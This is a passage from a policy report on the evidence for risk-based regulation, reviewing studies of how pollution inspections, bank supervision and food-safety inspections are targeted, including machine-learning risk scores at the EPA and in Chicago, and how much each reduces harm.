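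The mechanism is clearest in the 2019 draft, where the two figures are 167 and 533 per cent. Once fines no longer rise, plants with expensive repairs find it cheaper to keep paying them. The share of plants with high priority violations grows from 1.3 to 30 per cent, and those plants remain in violation. In a version of the model where all plants have the same costs, pollution damage rises by only about a fifth. Most of the effect therefore comes from a minority of plants that make repairs only when fines rise, and its size depends on how well the model estimates their costs. The estimates are also imprecise. In the draft, the average fine per plant needed to hold pollution constant rises from $300 a quarter to $1,900, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $1,560 to $5,150.

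Further escalation may also bring little benefit. Doubling the fines for high priority violators cut the simulated damage by less than 3 per cent.

For a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors, the main limitation is that the simulations hold the chance of an inspection in each category constant and change only the fines and the burden of being labelled a high priority violator. The results support punishing repeat offenders more heavily, but they don't show how much pollution would rise if the EPA inspected those plants no more often than others.

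The data are also rough, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The EPA does not record investments, so the researchers inferred them, mostly from notes that a violation had been resolved. They checked this against Texas records of pollution control devices and found a new device within a year for 45 per cent of the inferred investments at plants in both datasets. They counted plants with overdue inspections as complying unless there was some sign of a violation. Emissions data came from a national inventory for 2008 and 2011 and covered 59 per cent of observations in those years.

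### Predicting who will break the rules

If Gujarat's officials did well with very little information, a regulator with better predictions might do much better. Under the US Clean Water Act, the EPA and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than a tenth of them in a year. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection. They calculated that inspectors could detect over seven times as many violations as they do now if they were sent to the facilities with the highest predicted risk.

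A regulator could hardly adopt that plan as it stands, because it would leave most facilities with no chance of inspection and move inspections from some states to others. When Hino and colleagues gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept each state within its budget, the gain fell to a doubling, according to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

The doubling is itself a prediction. Models of this kind are trained on past inspections, and inspectors did not choose those sites at random. A model might therefore tell bad sites from good ones among those that already looked suspicious, but do badly on the rest.

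The EPA tested this problem in the field with hazardous waste inspections. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* explains that only about 2 per cent of sites had the inspection records the model needed. The researchers expected the model to produce a 46 per cent increase in the rate at which inspections found severe violations, but could not know whether that would hold for the other sites. They therefore ran a multi-year test in which the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to be inspected. The model raised the rate by 79 per cent. In early figures from University of Chicago (2019) slides, the rate was 22 per cent for the EPA's choices and 40 per cent for the model's. According to the E&E Lab, the Chicago group that built the model, the earlier calculations had not convinced the agency's regulators, but after the test the EPA decided to use the model nationwide.

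This is good evidence that a risk score can find more offenders than experienced officials do, which is the second premise of the case for risk-based regulation. It is much weaker evidence on pollution, because the test counted severe violations, not escaped waste. A severe violation at a small site counts the same as one at a large site, and nobody measured how much the owners cleaned up afterwards. The effect on harm also depends on how the agency uses the gain. According to estimates in the slides, the EPA made about 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in 2017 and could have used the model either to find 214 additional severe violators or to find the same number with 535 fewer inspections. Pollution would probably fall under the first option but might rise under the second, because 535 fewer sites would be inspected.

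Regulators are going ahead without this evidence. *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (Envirotec, 2026) reports that in August 2026 England's Environment Agency was moving from routine visits towards a system that uses machine learning to spot anomalies in waste firms' returns and decide which sites to assess and when. The agency also plans to use financial data to identify firms whose insolvency might leave pollution behind. Its stated aim is to find and follow up non-compliance, which is again an output rather than an outcome.

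J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* proposes another American trial, in which Clean Air Act inspectors would get access to risk predictions in stages, in random order. The researchers estimate that the predictions could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations, but only if inspectors use them. Better predictions also can't make up for missed inspections. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reported that the EPA's inspector general had found that a fifth of large hazardous waste generators were not inspected between 2020 and 2024.

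### Pollution that moves out of sight

All these studies face the objection that a polluter may respond to closer inspection by polluting when or where nobody is looking. A factory can switch its filters on when inspectors arrive and off when they leave. A company with two plants can move its dirtiest process to the one with the better risk score. A plant that expects inspectors to sample only its chimney can put more waste into the river.

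Some polluters cut emissions only while they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, as US regulators announced in 2015. Factories are harder to study, because the usual way to learn what a factory emits is to visit it. Injuries at inspected companies' other sites fell after an OSHA visit, but this is weak evidence about pollution, because employers can't postpone accidents until the inspector has gone, as they might with emissions.

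If plants do shift their pollution, this would distort some of the studies' results more than others. The Gujarat researchers kept their survey readings from the board, so a plant had less reason to cut its pollution just for the survey team, provided its managers knew and believed this. The threefold estimate is more vulnerable, because in the model a plant either runs its controls or doesn't, and cannot run them only for visitors. The hazardous waste test could have a different problem, because a firm that has learned to hide its violations will look clean whoever chose it for inspection. The hit rate would then rise while the most skilful offenders went on polluting.

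Risk scores may make the problem worse if firms can work out what raises them. Hino and colleagues treated gaming as one of the practical constraints on any new way of allocating inspections. Hampton's random visits and a minimum chance of inspection for every facility both address hiding in a low-risk category, but they don't catch a plant that cleans up for an hour at a time. Catching that requires measurements that are continuous or that the plant can't predict. The E&E Lab is building models for air and water inspections that use satellite data to detect when and where plants release pollutants. Such data would also let researchers compare emissions at inspected and uninspected plants between visits, a comparison that is still needed to test targeting.

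## Supervision and risk-taking by banks

Inspectors can measure a dyeworks' discharge on the day they visit, but reckless lending takes longer to show up because a bank may look very healthy while its new borrowers are still paying. Governments therefore supervise banks. Officials with access to a bank's internal records continually review it, judge its loans and managers, and press for changes that no written rule requires. For example, a supervisor can tell a bank that its construction lending is growing too fast even if the bank meets the rule on how much capital it must have. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. The evidence on whether supervision lowers risk is better than one might expect, because on several occasions supervision changed while the rules did not.

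### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Few banks fail, especially among the large ones that supervisors watch most closely, so researchers usually measure bad loans or swings in profit instead of failures. A single failure also proves little about how well the bank was run or supervised. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing in Liberty Street Economics (2016), described a model in which a prudent bank with alert supervisors can still fail through bad luck.

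Supervisors also examine troubled banks more often. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential US records for 2000 to 2023 and found that examinations of the average bank began about 415 days apart. In a bank's last year before failure, the gap was 177 days, and each examination lasted almost three weeks longer. Simply comparing banks by how often they were examined would therefore mislead, as simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces does.

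### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, whose supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the thrifts. Thrifts took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers, but laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had let them move into riskier business, such as lending on commercial property and construction.

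Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. The one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states including Texas, and Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas. They succeeded in 1983, officially because Dallas had a better airport. The office moved that September, within months of the decision, and offered its staff little money to relocate. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's fuller 2018 draft, 37 of the 48 supervision staff resigned, including the division's chief. Almost all of the remaining eleven were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents were together responsible for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. In later years, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the maximum.

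A separate group of federal examiners, who checked the thrifts' accounts, mostly stayed in their jobs. But they could not judge what a loan was worth or order a thrift to correct anything, and the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 per cent, and many shrank from several days to less than a day.

Kandrac and Schlusche focused on the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts, because these faced the same capital requirements and investment limits as federal thrifts elsewhere. They compared the change in the district with the change in the rest of the country. To use invented figures, if risky loans rose from 10 to 16 per cent of assets in the district and from 8 to 9 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of losing the supervisors would be 6 minus 1, or 5 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel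 trends, as they did in the year before the office moved.

After the move, risky property lending as a share of assets rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets. Thrifts nationally had reported capital of about 3.5 per cent of assets by the mid-1980s, so modest losses on the new loans could make many of them insolvent.

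Kandrac and Schlusche estimated the number of additional failures by measuring how strongly risky loans and weak capital predicted failure at thrifts in other districts, then applying the result to the extra risk taken in this one. They arrived at about 24, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They observed the cost of each failure directly, and as a share of the failed thrift's assets it was 30 to 48 percentage points higher than elsewhere. Failing thrifts in the district had been short of capital for longer before they were closed, and they left fewer sound assets for a buyer to take over. The cost comparison is weaker than the one for lending because it does not include a period before the move.

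Texas had an oil and property boom in these years, which could have encouraged risky lending under any supervisor. Commercial banks in the district shared the local economy but had different supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with two commercial banks in the same district that were similar in size, capital, mortgage lending and reliance on deposits. Risky lending at these banks did not change detectably, and their failures cost no more than those of commercial banks elsewhere. Thrifts in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took more risk after the move than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. The thrifts also cannot have caused the result by seeking out a lenient regulator, a common problem in banking that Kandrac and Schlusche call "regulator shopping" in their 2017 draft.

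Early in 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, and many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76 per cent, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived, although they knew nothing about the local thrifts. This is weaker evidence than the rise after 1983, because the board sent the staff in response to conditions in the district, whereas the original move was unrelated to those conditions.

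The episode shows what happens when supervision almost disappears from an industry with little capital that has just been allowed into new, risky markets, but not what a 10% cut in supervision would do to ordinary banks. Kandrac and Schlusche are more confident, arguing, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), that if supervision mattered even under a regulator with a very poor reputation, modern supervisors should also limit risk. That is plausible, though modern banks have more capital to lose and may need less supervision.

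### Large banks in small districts

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a smaller and more ordinary difference in supervisory attention. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from the 1913 law that created it. Banking has since shifted around the country. At the end of 2014, the largest company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. Managers in each district give extra time to its largest companies, so a bank that ranks fourth in one district can get much more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another.

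Records of how supervisors spent their time from 2006 to 2014 show that the top-ranked banks got more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and supervisory rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

The top-ranked banks had steadier profits, and their share of loans in serious arrears was 15 to 25 per cent lower. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours reduces earnings volatility by 9 to 10 per cent, which protects a bank from default about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

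Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020) reports that the gap in bad loans opened mainly around the recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2007-09. An evaluation covering only a few good years might therefore have found that supervision did almost nothing. Consumer loans showed no gap even in recessions, possibly because banks make them by credit score and a supervisor's judgement can add little.

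The result assumes that a bank's rank within its district affects risk only through supervision. A bank that dominates its region might also be safer because it has loyal depositors or weak competitors. The results held when Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in further checks, on measures of how valuable the business was, but such matching cannot be complete. The comparison also excluded the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, because no lower-ranked bank in another district resembled them. The findings therefore cover only banks with assets up to about $100 billion.

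These districts may soon matter less. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that the Federal Reserve was regrouping supervision into five regions and planned to raise the size at which tougher standards apply. If managers keep giving more attention to the largest banks on their lists, some banks near the top of the old lists will lose attention for reasons unrelated to their risk, so researchers could repeat the study.

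### Stricter supervisors and the supply of loans

Bankers often object that strict supervision makes them lend less. Granja and Leuz (2017, revised 2022) tested this claim in *The Death of a Regulator*, using Congress's abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency had overseen about a tenth of US deposit-taking institutions and had a reputation for leniency, which became notorious after Washington Mutual and IndyMac collapsed during the financial crisis. In July 2011 its thrifts moved to two stricter agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

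The new supervisors made thrifts recognize more losses on their loans. Their formal agreements with thrifts were more likely to require better risk ratings, closer monitoring of collateral, or a review of whether senior managers were qualified. More directors and executives also left the thrifts.

The thrifts' lending to small businesses rose by about 10 per cent relative to that of other banks in the same county and year. The increase came from thrifts with above-average capital. Those with below-average capital lent less, as the bankers' objection would predict, because admitting losses used up capital they could not spare. Among the better-capitalised thrifts, lending rose most at those that had changed their board or executives or adopted formal risk models. Arrears did not rise, so Granja and Leuz conclude that better management had enabled the thrifts to lend safely to borrowers who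 are hard to assess.

Part of the increase may instead reflect the new supervisors' preferences. The increase was smaller where the local supervisory office already oversaw many banks that specialised in mortgages, and so had less reason to steer thrifts into other business. Granja and Leuz also could not observe individual borrowers. But random inspections of small Italian banks, which they cite, had a similar effect. The inspected banks moved their lending towards healthier firms, especially if they also improved their governance.

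Correia and colleagues found the opposite effect on lending during the financial crisis. Many smaller US banks alternate between federal examiners, who are stricter, and state examiners. Which examiner a bank had when the crisis began was close to random, and the difference in strictness lasted because overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled. Banks with federal examiners at that point recognised more losses, paid smaller dividends and cut lending of every kind. Granja and Leuz's well-capitalised thrifts changed supervisor after the worst of the crisis was over, which probably explains much of the difference between the two findings.

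The stricter examiners also raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, nearly doubling the average of 3.4 per cent. Both weak and strict supervision can increase failures, because a bank usually fails when officials close it. Weak supervision lets more banks become insolvent, as in the Dallas episode, while strict supervisors close insolvent banks that would otherwise have stayed open. In the crisis, strict examiners closed failing banks about a year sooner, and the losses to the deposit insurance fund were about 9 per cent lower relative to the banks' assets. Bank failures are therefore partly a result of regulators' decisions as well as a harm, and a regulator could reduce their number for several years by doing nothing.

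Judgement by individual examiners matters too. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, examined confidential Federal Reserve ratings of 2,593 bank-owning companies from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from past ratings, accounts and market data, which explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation. A rating one grade tougher than predicted led a bank to shrink its assets by 5.9 per cent and raise its capital ratio by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. After unexpectedly lenient ratings, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, against an average of 1.3 per cent. Examiners departed further from the prediction when they worked on site or lived near the bank, which suggests they had learned something that was not in the accounts. Some of the shrinking might have happened anyway, if examiners were tougher on banks that were already about to cut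 back, but the pattern held when a bank simply changed examiner.

### Which banks get the hours

All these studies rely on differences in supervision that arose for reasons other than risk, such as an airport, an old boundary or a rota. This makes their estimates of the effect of supervision credible, but it also means they provide little evidence on whether regulators send supervisors to the right banks. To decide where to send them, a regulator needs to know where another hour of supervision would prevent the most harm. In Dallas, thrifts with plenty of capital increased their risky lending as much as thrifts with little, which suggests that a risk score based on capital would not have identified the thrifts that supervisors had been restraining most. The same extra loans were still more dangerous at a thrift with less capital to absorb the losses.

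The most direct evidence on allocation comes from Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), who also used the Federal Reserve's records of hours in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*. They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank cuts its chance of failing or receiving a failing rating in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. For the worst-rated banks the cut is 8 points. This favours targeting by risk, but the difference in gain per hour is smaller than these figures suggest, because the worst-rated banks already get more than three times the hours of the safest ones and doubling their hours takes correspondingly more time.

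Eisenbach and colleagues modelled how supervisors would divide their hours if they cared equally about distress at safe and risky banks. Supervisors did favour risky banks, but less than the model recommends. Shifting to the recommended allocation would lower the average chance of severe stress by about 0.17 percentage points, while ignoring risk altogether would raise it by about 0.39 points. By this estimate, the Federal Reserve's targeting achieves about 70 per cent of the reduction in risk possible with the same staff. These figures come from simulations, as in the studies of OSHA and Gujarat, and they assume that supervisors' choices reveal what they care about. Supervisors may instead underestimate the danger at weak banks.

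The right allocation of supervisors also depends on how much harm a bank's failure would do. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved supervisors towards large banks. Other things being equal, supervisory hours rose by about 90 per cent at banks with assets above $10 billion and fell by about 20 per cent at smaller ones. Risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so the average bank became riskier. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on how many small-bank failures are as bad as one large-bank failure, and Eisenbach and colleagues decline to choose a figure.

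They are less hesitant about the total, roughly calculating that 1 per cent more hours would cost the Federal Reserve $16 million and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. If two other federal agencies had to expand in step, the cost would be $47 million. Yet Ryan (2026), in *The oversight gap*, described shrinking workforces at the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the FDIC in August 2026.

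Supervisors allocate their hours partly by banks' ratings, which run from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). Correia and colleagues tested how well these ratings predict failure. They predict it very well shortly beforehand, and in the last year before failure only 7 per cent of ratings were 1 or 2, so Silicon Valley Bank, which had a 2 before it collapsed in 2023, was unusual. But supervisors help decide when a bank closes, so a rating of 5 partly reflects what they are about to do. Over the five years before failure, more than half of the ratings were 1 or 2, and at longer horizons simple measures from the banks' published accounts predicted failure better than the ratings did.

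A regulator that waits for a bad rating before adding examiners will therefore tend to send them after the bank has made its bad loans, when they can reduce the cost of the failure but cannot prevent the lending. How strictly examiners rate banks also varies over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that, relative to predictions from the data, examiners were most lenient during the 2007-09 crisis, strictest in 2014, and lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

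## Food inspection by risk and its effect on illness

Food poisoning sickens about 48 million people in the United States every year, puts 128,000 in hospital and kills 3,000, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Officials can link few of these illnesses to a particular factory or restaurant, so food agencies mostly count visits and violations. This makes it harder to learn whether risk-based inspection reduces illness, even though food poisoning is much more common than bank failure and should be easier to study. The few studies that measure illness or contamination mainly test the safety duties that firms carry out themselves, and provide little evidence about which firms to inspect.

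### Every three years or every five

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80 per cent of the US food supply, and the Department of Agriculture oversees meat and poultry. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the FDA sorts food factories, packers and warehouses into two tiers. It must inspect a high-risk plant at least once every three years and any other plant at least once every five. To decide the tier, officials consider whether the plant handles a food with a history of recalls or outbreaks, such as infant formula, and whether inspectors have found violations at the plant or linked it to a recent outbreak.

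Over 15 years, a high-risk plant should get five visits and a low-risk plant three, which is milder targeting than Gujarat's pollution board uses.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA missed about 7 per cent of the high-risk plants due for inspection in fiscal 2019, 40 per cent in 2020 and 49 per cent in 2021. FDA officials blamed a government shutdown and then the pandemic, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). The true shortfall was larger, because the FDA also counts attempted inspections, in which an investigator arrives to find the plant shut, towards its targets. GAO calculated that these attempts made up nearly a third of the domestic inspections counted since 2018.

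The cuts also fell on the wrong tier, the high-risk plants. In 2017 the FDA inspected 6,942 high-risk plants and 5,653 others. The inspector general's more recent yearly averages are 4,326 and 5,913, so visits to high-risk plants fell by more than a third while visits to the rest rose slightly. The five-year deadline may be partly to blame, because it makes the agency spend staff time on plants it considers low-risk. Inspecting a low-risk plant also costs about half as much ($14,900 against $28,600), so it is a cheaper way to raise the number of visits. Some of the shift may only reflect how officials classify plants, since GAO counted about 17,000 high-risk plants and the inspector general about 22,000, out of roughly the same total of 75,000.

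The number of plants where inspectors found significant violations also fell, from 614 in 2004 to 56 in 2023. Fewer inspections explain little of the recent decline, because between 2017 and 2023 the number of plants inspected fell by a fifth, while the number with significant violations fell by three-quarters. Plants may have become cleaner, inspectors may have become more lenient, or inspections may have shifted towards plants that were never very dirty. The inspector general recommended that the FDA find out the cause.

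When inspectors find a serious violation, the FDA is slow to return. The inspector general examined 769 significant violations and found that the agency had reinspected within six months in only 9 per cent of cases. In 60 per cent, it took more than a year or never went back. At one Florida plant, investigators found *Listeria monocytogenes*, a potentially deadly bacterium that grows at refrigerator temperatures, at four consecutive inspections. The inspector general had also criticised late follow-up in an earlier report, according to Food Safety Magazine.

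The FDA agreed with all four of the inspector general's recommendations, but HHS OIG still lists them as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027. GAO had also found that the FDA had no goals or measures to show whether its inspections help to keep food safe, and its recommendation to develop some was still open in June 2026. Nobody can therefore say how many illnesses, if any, the missed inspections caused.

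### A Canadian plant's score

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses a much finer scale. Its model starts from the 18 pathogens that cause more than 99 per cent of the country's microbial food-borne disease and measures the damage each one does in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost. The agency estimates how much of that damage comes from each type of product, such as cheese made with pasteurised milk, and divides it among the plants that make the product according to their activities and output. It then adjusts the result for each plant:

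plant's risk = its share of the disease burden × adjustment for its controls and record

Inherent risk factors, which concern the food and the process, account for most of the first term. Mitigation factors are precautions, such as employing someone dedicated to quality or regularly testing for microbes. Compliance factors are the plant's history of inspections, complaints, recalls and penalties. Food safety experts chose the factors and their weights in a series of structured surveys. The final figure puts the plant in one of seven categories, where 1 is the riskiest. The agency uses the category, among other things, to plan inspections.

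Auditors ran an invented dairy through the model to see what moves the score. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Audit of Establishment-based Risk Assessment Model* (2025) gives these results:

| Dairy making 15 million kg a year | Risk result | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Usual controls, satisfactory inspections | 0.38 | 5 |
| Extra zero typed into the production volume | 3.84 | 4 |
| Zero left out of the production volume | 0.04 | 6 |
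| Two failed results for sanitation | 3.10 | 4 |
| One confirmed complaint about microbes | 0.41 | 5 |
| Five such complaints and a serious recall | 2.56 | 4 |

The score rises in proportion to output, so a typing error in the output figure can change it more than two sanitation failures. Weighting by output is still sensible, since contamination at a bigger dairy reaches more people.

The agency tested the model during development by comparing its scores with senior inspectors' own assessments of the plants. Agreement shows that the model reproduces experienced judgement, which is useful for applying that judgement consistently to thousands of plants, but it doesn't show that the judgement is right. Experts had chosen the factors and weights, so the model and the inspectors could easily share a bias, such as too much faith in tidy paperwork, and misjudge the same plants. The EPA's hazardous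 waste trial suggests that a model that only matches officials' judgement may also fall well short of what is possible.

To test the scores' predictive validity, researchers would score the plants and then record which ones later had contaminated products or made people ill. Researchers have checked risk scores for English hospitals and universities against later inspections in a similar way. The test would have to include some plants with low scores, because otherwise researchers would miss false negatives.

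The agency would have struggled to run that test with its own records. In the files that auditors sampled from 2023 and 2024, the model had left out 76 per cent of complaints and 77.5 per cent of recalls because the older database had no field linking them to a plant. Data-entry errors kept out 15.6 per cent of complaints and 13.2 per cent of recalls. If no file had both faults, fewer than one in ten complaints and recalls reached the model. Staff added the missing identifiers to five years of recall files by hand in spring 2025, but the agency is still looking for a lasting solution for complaints.

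Plants supply much of the remaining data through a questionnaire. Until the agency decided to make it compulsory, a plant that left it blank received the average category for its type of food, so plants that were worse than average benefited from not answering.

### One European rule, four ways of scoring

European Union law has required member states to inspect food businesses "on a risk basis" since 2004. The law lists what inspectorates must consider, including the hazards of the product, the firm's past compliance and the reliability of its own checks, but lets them decide how to combine these factors. *Why regulators assess risk differently* (Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues, 2022) uses official documents and 50 interviews to compare how England (then in the EU), Germany, France and the Netherlands combined these factors.

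| Country | How it scores a business | Businesses it tends to target |
|---|---|---|
| England | Adds points for hazard, compliance and confidence in management | A wide range |
| Germany | Adds points for hazard and many detailed checks on hygiene and controls | A wide range, with small firms often scored as riskier |
| France | Multiplies three hazard scores by one for past record | Large producers |
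| Netherlands | Used past record alone, then stopped scoring individual firms | Firms with violations, now problem areas in the food chain |

The French formula multiplies the risk of the activity (10 to 40), the volume of production (1 to 4), the vulnerability of the customers (1 or 2) and the past record (1 for the best, 4 for the worst). A large, high-hazard producer that has a spotless record and supplies vulnerable people scores 40 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 320. A small producer with the same hazard, ordinary customers and the worst record scores 40 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 160. The formula therefore rates the large firm as twice as risky, whereas the English and German systems would rank the small firm higher. The past record also does little to separate French firms, because most get a B and inspectors rarely award the best or worst grade.

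Borraz and colleagues attribute the differences to national law and business organisation. French inspectors worry that judging managers' attitudes would breach the constitutional principle of equal treatment. German inspectors need detailed criteria that will stand up if a firm challenges them in court. The Dutch government trusted trade associations to run their own certification schemes, so its inspectorate could concentrate on firms with a bad record.

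The Dutch method failed because it scored businesses on past inspections, and too few of those were recent. Staff cuts had reduced the number of inspections by about a quarter between 2010 and 2017. In 2020, senior inspectors estimated that more than half of food businesses were in the category for firms without an up-to-date record.

The disagreement between countries doesn't prove that any of these scores is wrong. France's attention to big producers looks reasonable after contaminated baby milk from a French dairy company infected 37 babies across Europe with salmonella. A regulator that cares most about the largest possible outbreak should give size a lot of weight. But the European Commission's auditors, who check whether each country's inspections are risk-based, accepted nearly all of these methods without requiring evidence that one predicted illness better than another. As a result,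 a cheese factory could be a high priority for inspection in one country and a low priority in the next, even if it sold the same cheese in both.

### Chicago's forecasts

Restaurants are easier to study because cities inspect many of them. Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. In 2015 its health department began using a statistical model to decide which establishments to visit first. The model estimates the chance that an inspector will find a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. It uses past violations, the time since the last visit, the weather, nearby burglaries and other predictors.

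Chicago tested its model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors had found critical violations at 258 establishments, 141 of them (55 per cent) in the first month. In the model's order, they would have found 178 (69 per cent) in that month, according to Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015). In a random order, they would have found about half.

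Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, reexamined the city's published code and data. In the simulation, inspectors using the model would have found critical violations an average of 7.4 days earlier, although they would have reached some restaurants with violations later than they really did. The calculation assumes that a restaurant with a violation on the day of its real inspection would have had the same one on any other day in the two months. This is doubtful, because temperature violations are more common in summer.

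The best predictor was which inspector had visited last. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the strictest group found critical violations in 41 per cent of its inspections, against 2 per cent for the most lenient. If one of the strictest inspectors had made the last visit, the model multiplied a restaurant's predicted odds of a violation by 4.7, even if the restaurant had passed. The model put all 99 such restaurants in the test among the first 234 to be visited.

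Inspectors found critical violations at 43 of the 99, so the prediction was fairly good. But strict inspectors may have been working in worse neighbourhoods, or may have returned to the same restaurants and been strict again. In the second case, the model was partly predicting the inspector's strictness rather than conditions in the kitchen.

Kannan and colleagues then looked for an effect in real inspections after the city adopted the model. If routine visits were catching problems sooner, inspectors answering complaints should have found violations no more often than before. Instead, inspectors found violations more often on both complaint and routine visits. City officials said that changes they had made after feedback from the state health department could explain the rise, so the data can't show whether the model worked.

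No one measured whether fewer customers fell ill, either. According to Kannan and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether compliance with restaurant inspections reduces outbreaks, so finding violations a week earlier might prevent many illnesses or hardly any. An experiment in Chicago tested a system called FINDER, which used Google searches and location data to identify restaurants whose visitors later looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Inspectors found critical violations at 52 per cent of the places it flagged, compared with 23 per cent on routine visits. But it flagged only 132 places, and it could flag a restaurant only after people had become ill.

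Chicago's model changes the order of inspections but not their frequency, so inspectors still visit every restaurant. An advantage of this over exempting low-scoring restaurants is that the city can learn when a low score was wrong.

### Salmonella after the hazard-analysis rule

The largest claims about reducing food-borne illness concern a different policy. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture announced a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant lists the ways its food could become dangerous and finds the steps where it can control them, such as chilling a carcass. It sets a limit for each step, monitors it and corrects any lapse. The rule also introduced testing for salmonella. Plants had to comply between 1997 and 2000, depending on their size. This policy is risk-based in that it makes firms manage their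 own risks, and we can learn little from it about how to target inspections.

Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, two scientists at the department's own inspection service, credited the rule with about 190,000 fewer salmonella cases from chicken in 2000 than in 1995 (*HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken*, Food Safety News, 2012). Over the same period, the share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56 per cent, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. The number of illnesses is a model's estimate, and because the comparison is of the same industry before and after the rule, anything else that made chicken cleaner in those years would count as a benefit of the rule.

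Hospital records are less encouraging. *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly* (Chui, Webb and colleagues, 2009) analysed 27,790 hospital stays between 1991 and 2004 and tested whether the trend changed at the start of 1997, allowing for the yearly summer peak. It found no change nationally, and its estimates imply that the rate fell by about 4.6 per cent a year both before and after. The decline became steeper on the Pacific coast and stopped in a group of south-eastern states, while no other region showed a statistically significant change.

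This is weak evidence against the rule. The records do not show which food caused each infection, so a rise in cases from other foods could have masked a fall in cases from chicken. The estimates are also imprecise. About 1.4 million Americans a year caught salmonella in this period, so 190,000 fewer cases would be a fall of about 14 per cent. Spread over the eight years after 1997, that would add less than 2 percentage points to the yearly decline. The margin of error for the later trend runs from a yearly fall of about 1 per cent to one of about 7.5 per cent, so Chui and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of that size. They also had no comparison group, and noted that hospital stays might have been higher without the rule.

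A similar rule for fruit and vegetable juice has been better tested. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, compared changes in affected and unaffected groups, as the study of the Dallas thrifts did, and estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. This is the clearest evidence here that a risk-based food rule reduced illness, but it again concerns what firms had to do, not which firms inspectors visited.

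The regulator's choice of what to measure also matters. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture tightened its salmonella standard for whole chickens, and by 2013 only 3.9 per cent of samples tested positive. But most people buy chicken in pieces, and a national survey in 2012 found that 24 per cent of raw parts were contaminated, according to the federal surveillance report *Incidence and Trends of Infection with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*. A plant could meet the standard for whole chickens and still sell many contaminated parts.

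### Boar's Head

In 2024, deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people in 19 states with listeria. Sixty went to hospital and ten died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant.

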